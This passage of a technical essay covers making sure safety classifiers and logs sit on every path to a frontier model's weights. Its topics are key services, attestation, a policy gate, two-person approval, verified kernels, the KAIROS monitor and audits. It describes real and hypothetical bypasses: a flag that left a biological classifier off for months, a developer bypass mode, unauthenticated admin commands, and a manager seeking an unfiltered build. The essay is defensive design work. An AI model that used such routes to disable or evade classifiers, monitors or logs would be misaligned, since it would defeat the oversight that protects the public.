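| Approval by two people | no single account changed the rules | collusion, or a second person who doesn't read |
| Records that nobody can alter | the history is the original one | events that nothing recorded |
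| Outside tests of each path | the check ran when the tester tried it | paths that nobody listed |

The key service needs the most care. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that anyone who can edit its policy can in effect decrypt the weights, which is the same problem as Saltzer and Schroeder's puzzle about O'Hara. Using the cloud host's key service is most convenient, but an attacker who takes over one administrator's account may then be able to grant themselves the key. A lab can instead run its own key service, or put the service inside a TEE so that the key never leaves protected memory, but both options are harder to build. For very risky models, the lab can also keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

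The gate is the small program that decides whether to release an answer. It identifies the user, finds the rule, writes the log and waits for the classifier's verdict, so it shouldn't need to contain any knowledge of biology. "No exempt flags" still allows exemptions, but each one is a policy entry with a person's name, a checkpoint, a subject and an end date, which the gate looks up like any other rule.

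The value of a second approver depends on how closely that person looks. Suppose 200 people can change the classifier's settings alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly, through error, malice or a stolen account. The chance of at least one wrong change in a year is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Requiring a second person to approve each change lowers the figure to about 0.02 if that person misses one bad change in ten, but only to about 0.10 if they miss half.

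The lab can make a record hard to alter by including a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An insider who controlled the whole record could still rebuild it from the beginning, so the lab should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the lab.

### A new checkpoint

The engineer with the nightly script is a good test of this design because she wants to use a day-old checkpoint that nobody has tested.

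1. The training software saves the checkpoint in encrypted form, with a new key from the key service. The service adds a signed entry to the inventory, giving the checkpoint's fingerprint, the model it came from and the status "untested".
2. She edits her script that afternoon. The inference service finds no policy for the checkpoint and refuses the request.
3. She asks for one. Somebody who owns the model and somebody from the safety team sign a rule that lets her team use it for 30 days with all classifiers on.
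4. A server starts the approved software. The key service checks the attestation and sends the key.
5. The server decrypts the weights and compares their fingerprint with the inventory, so nobody can substitute a different checkpoint under the same name.
6. The script sends its first bug. The gate checks who is asking, finds the rule and logs the prompt, and the input classifier reads it.
7. The model writes an answer and the output classifier reads that. The gate logs the answer with the verdict, waits for the log to confirm, and then releases the answer.

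The other 499 bugs need only the last two steps. If the log goes down at 3 am, she will find errors in the morning instead of fixed code and will probably complain.

She could also try to load the weights in her own job on the cluster, as she could before, but the file would be encrypted and the key service wouldn't give her script the key.

Training is the weak point because the key service has to approve training software too, and someone who can edit that software could add a few lines that save the model's answers. Researchers change that code many times a day, and requiring two signatures for every change would nearly halt their work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left training out of scope. A lab could let researchers edit freely inside an isolated network and check what leaves it, but that control is weaker than the one on the inference service.

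### An attempted exemption

Suppose a manager on the hypothetical lab's rating site wants to turn off the biological classifier for contractors because false alarms are slowing them down. At Anthropic, a single flag kept such a classifier off for contractors for eleven months.

She first requests an exemption for "all users of the site". The policy allows exemptions only for named people, so the request fails before anyone reviews it. She then asks an administrator to run a version of the service without the classifier. He builds one, but its fingerprint isn't on the approved list, so his server never gets the key.

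The manager could add the new fingerprint to the list, but that requires a second signature from someone outside his team, and the request goes into a record he can't edit. The second person asks what the new version is for. After some argument, the manager gets an exemption for 20 named red-teamers, in biology only, for two weeks. The classifier still reads their conversations and logs what it would have blocked, because the exemption changes only how the gate responds to the classifier's verdict.

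A tired colleague might have signed without asking, and the contractors would have had unfiltered answers, as in the real case. But the record would show who had approved the version and when, and an auditor reading the approved list would see that it had no classifier.

### Checking the policy itself

A lab that turns its exemptions into policy entries will edit the policy often, and small edits can have surprising effects. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy checker for agents. The checker's core rules come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

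They give the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The policy lists the permission for B first, then the one for A, and each call uses up the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up and leaves none for B, so a job that deletes A and then B fails. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the original policy forbade.

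Agenra can certify that an edit keeps every old job working. Of 51 edits that its developers wrote, it certified all 21 that did and none of the other 30. A certified edit can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two keeps every old job working. Agenra can separately search for forbidden sequences of actions up to a chosen length. In one test, searching six steps took under a second and searching eight took about two and a half minutes. If that growth continued, ten steps would take about eight hours.

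The checker can also tie a reviewer's approval to one exact action. If the agent changes the text after approval or tries to use the approval twice, the checker refuses the action. A lab could use the same rule for its most sensitive exemptions.

The proofs explicitly assume that actions arrive one at a time, that tools do only what their descriptions declare, that a layer of ordinary Python code translates the policy correctly, and that every action goes through the checker. Shivakumar and colleagues state that none of their results verifies the complete system. A lab couldn't simply reuse the proofs for a public inference service, which handles thousands of requests at once. It would also have to ensure complete mediation by other means, since Agenra assumes it.

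### How near practice comes

Apple has probably gone furthest in public. Its *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that run AI requests from customers' devices, and requires that Apple's own staff have no privileged way around the protections. Apple left remote shells and interactive debugging tools out of the servers (quoted in Gruber 2024). It also promised to publish the software of every production build. Willison (2024) found this promise and the technical enforcement the most impressive parts.

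*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple extends this to Google's data centres. Apple counts every component there as part of the trusted base, from the firmware up, because it doesn't want to rely on confidential computing alone. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware. For the parts that could leak user data, attestation uses at least two roots of trust from different vendors, so stealing one vendor's signing key shouldn't be enough to forge an attestation.

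A frontier lab could copy much of Apple's design, with two changes. First, the lab's key service would have to check the server. Apple's system is designed to protect users' privacy, so the user's device makes this check before sending anything, but a customer who wants unfiltered answers has no reason to make it. Second, a lab that wants to detect repeated attempts at misuse would need to keep a log, whereas Apple's servers keep nothing after answering.

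Other companies are building confidential inference for the same reason as Apple, to keep customers' data private. OpenAI began testing it with a small group of customers in November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Cohere already sells a version and plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere's *Security Model* sets out what customers have to trust and which risks remain, which is more than most labs have published about their safeguards.

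A provider that can't see the traffic can still run a classifier on it inside the TEE. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the company sees only the category and severity of an alert from Private Safety Processing, unless the customer shares more. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, argues that attestation and encryption can strengthen safety as well as privacy. This approach is promising for a lab with many cloud partners, because attestation could show the lab that its classifier is running on a partner's servers.

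The same method might work for a copy of the model on a customer's own machines. NVIDIA has published a design that gives the model's owner exclusive control of the weights on those machines. The owner could then make the weights unlock only together with its classifier. But NVIDIA doesn't claim that the design protects against physical attacks, which the customer could attempt because the machines are in its own building.

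Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes progress on the inventory and the records. In October, Anthropic reported on its prototype for checking which weights produced an output, and said that it now signs all internal token traffic. Signing had already revealed one harmless error. A signature can show that nobody changed an answer after the model wrote it. If the gate signed each answer together with the classifier's verdict, every website and internal tool could refuse to display an answer without that signature, which would add a second check with little overhead.

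Attested services have also failed in practice. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two cases from November. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers to see whether anyone used them. Afterwards the reseller OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which sells only attested inference. The breached server had been running in a developer bypass mode, so the protection was off. This closely resembles what happened with Anthropic's internal-use flag.

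At NEAR AI the protection was on, but the code running inside it was flawed. The serving software accepted some administrative commands without a password, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker reached it and ran malicious code. Volunteer auditors had noted the missing password as early as August but missed the other flaws that made it dangerous. Miller found only one professional audit of any of this software, from 2025, so publishing the code did not mean that enough people had read it.

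### Security kernels and seL4

Engineers have been trying to build a small, verifiable core since the Anderson report. They called it a security kernel, a minimal operating system that makes every access decision and leaves everything else to untrusted software. Walker's *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* reviewed the effort for the US Department of Defense in 1980, when about half a dozen projects were under way.

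Hardware partly determined how small a kernel could be. On the PDP-11, a popular computer, devices such as disks could write directly to memory, so the software that ran each device had to go inside the kernel. A Honeywell machine had extra protection hardware, so its kernel could leave that software out. AI labs face the same issue with GPUs. If a GPU can't protect its own memory, the software that controls it has to be part of the trusted base.

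Walker thought the highest risks were in the specification, which describes exactly what the kernel should do, and in the code that implemented it. Verifying the compiler, which turns that code into machine instructions, was beyond the state of the art. He concluded that sites would still need guards, vetted staff and regular hardware tests.

The best-known success came in 2009, when a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of a kernel called seL4 does what its specification describes. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including time spent developing methods and tools. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of lower-level code were correct, though later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

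At a rate of about 435 lines per person-year, verifying a gate of 5,000 lines would take 11 or 12 person-years, which any frontier lab could afford. The 194,000-line kernel of Son's Anima OS would take about 450 person-years, and Linux would take tens of thousands.

AI should lower these figures a lot. Models can now write long proofs, and a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a lab doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. If AI cut the work of writing proofs by a factor of ten, verifying the gate would take about one person-year and verifying the Anima kernel about 45. A lab could also redo the proof whenever it changed the code, which may matter more than the first proof.

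There is still little direct evidence for software like this. Agenra shows that three academics can produce a working checker with a proved core. They disclose that AI tools helped write code and experiment scripts, but not whether the tools also helped with the proofs or how much labour the work took. Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't help with the part Walker ranked as riskiest, deciding what the theorem should say, which a person still has to do. A proof that the gate obeys its policy is no use if the policy has no entry for the rating site. And if AI makes code as easy to produce as proofs, the amount of unverified software around the gate will probably keep growing.

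### One core or several layers

One objection is that a lab can prove things about the gate, but the harm depends mostly on the classifier, which nobody can verify. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to combine a gate with a classifier. Its monitor sits outside an agent's isolated machine and sees every file and network operation that leaves it. A fixed policy settles most cases. When the policy can't decide, the monitor holds the action, lets the agent carry on with a temporary copy of its files, and later asks another language model whether to release the held action.

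That second model is outside the trusted base. Hempel and colleagues assume that it will sometimes be wrong and that attackers will try to fool it, so it may decide only the cases the policy passes to it and can't release anything the policy forbids. On a standard test, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. When the monitor blocked every unclear case, security was about the same, but the agent finished only 42.7 per cent of the tasks.

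KAIROS doesn't cover harm from an answer's text alone, which is the harm a biological classifier is meant to prevent. Its division of labour could still apply to text, with the gate guaranteeing that a classifier has checked the answer and the classifier deciding whether to release it, within limits it can't change. For text, the classifier will decide nearly every case, so its errors matter much more than they do in KAIROS.

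Another objection is that a single gate is a single point of failure. If it crashes, every product stops, and if it has a flaw, every path is open. Running many copies helps with crashes but not with flaws, because every copy has the same flaws. Releasing each new version of the gate to 1 per cent of traffic first would catch some of these. Outages are still a real drawback, and during a long one somebody senior will want to turn the gate off. It would be wise to decide in advance who may do that, and to require the same two signatures.

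Researchers who study a model's internal workings also need exceptions, because they have to read its weights and intermediate calculations, which a gate for questions and answers cannot provide. It is reasonable to put this work in a separate environment with tight limits on what leaves it, and to accept that the lab will know less about what happens there. The exemptions should expire, because a permanent one will eventually apply to people or models that nobody had in mind. Renewal takes a researcher only a few minutes every month or so.

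The best argument against the whole approach is that several ordinary layers may protect better than one excellent core, and sooner. Imagine three layers that each fail 20 per cent of the time. If they are independent, they all fail together in 0.8 per cent of cases, slightly better than a core that fails in 1 per cent. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of some shared cause, such as a common login, that disables all three. Then the figure is

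0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058.

The failures of 2026 suggest that layers of protection at AI labs often fail from shared causes, so something needs to keep the layers separate. A small core can do this well by ensuring that no setting turns off both the blocking and the log, and that taking over one service doesn't give anyone the credentials for the next. The layers (trained refusals, classifiers, monitors that read the logs, and people) then handle the cases the core can't evaluate.

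A lab that can build only part of this should probably begin with the inventory and with denying access when a policy is missing. Neither needs special hardware, and together they would have stopped a forgotten platform from working. Attested hardware matters more when the threat is an administrator or a cloud host.

### What an auditor could check now

Most labs' trusted bases are years away from full verification, but an auditor can already test whether a classifier runs on each path. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Checking mediation is an audit of systems, which they think requires little specialist knowledge of AI because ordinary skills in auditing computer security carry over.

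The auditor should begin with the weights. The lab's storage records show where the copies are, and its cluster records show which machines have loaded them. The lab needs to explain any machine that has loaded the weights but is not on its list of products.

Next, the auditor can send a test message down every path. Antivirus companies have long tested their scanners with a harmless file that every scanner is meant to flag as a virus. A lab could choose a meaningless phrase that its classifiers always block. If the phrase gets an answer on some path, the classifier isn't running there. One message isn't enough, because the fault may affect only some servers. If one request in ten skips the classifier at random, ten messages have about a 65 per cent chance of revealing the fault, and 50 have more than a 99 per cent chance.

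For each path, the auditor can also compare how many requests the model answered, how many the classifier read and how many the log recorded. These counts should be equal, apart from requests blocked before they reached the model. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, the classifier's count would have been zero while the gap was open. The count of answers should come from the machines that run the model, since a service that skips the classifier may also skip the log.

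The auditor can check exemptions by asking for the full list, picking some at random, and looking for two approvals, a reason and an end date for each. An engineer can switch off the log on a test server while the auditor watches whether the model stops answering. The auditor should also ask who can currently change the classifier's settings without anyone else's agreement, and report it as a finding if the lab needs a week to work out the answer.

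If a gap opens at a random time, an annual audit would find it about six months later on average. Gomez and colleagues include continuous auditing among the options, and comparing counts would suit it because a program can do it every day. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside evaluators usually get, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them. These evaluators could compare the counts, but they would need access to the cluster's own job records, because only those records show a script that loads the weights directly.
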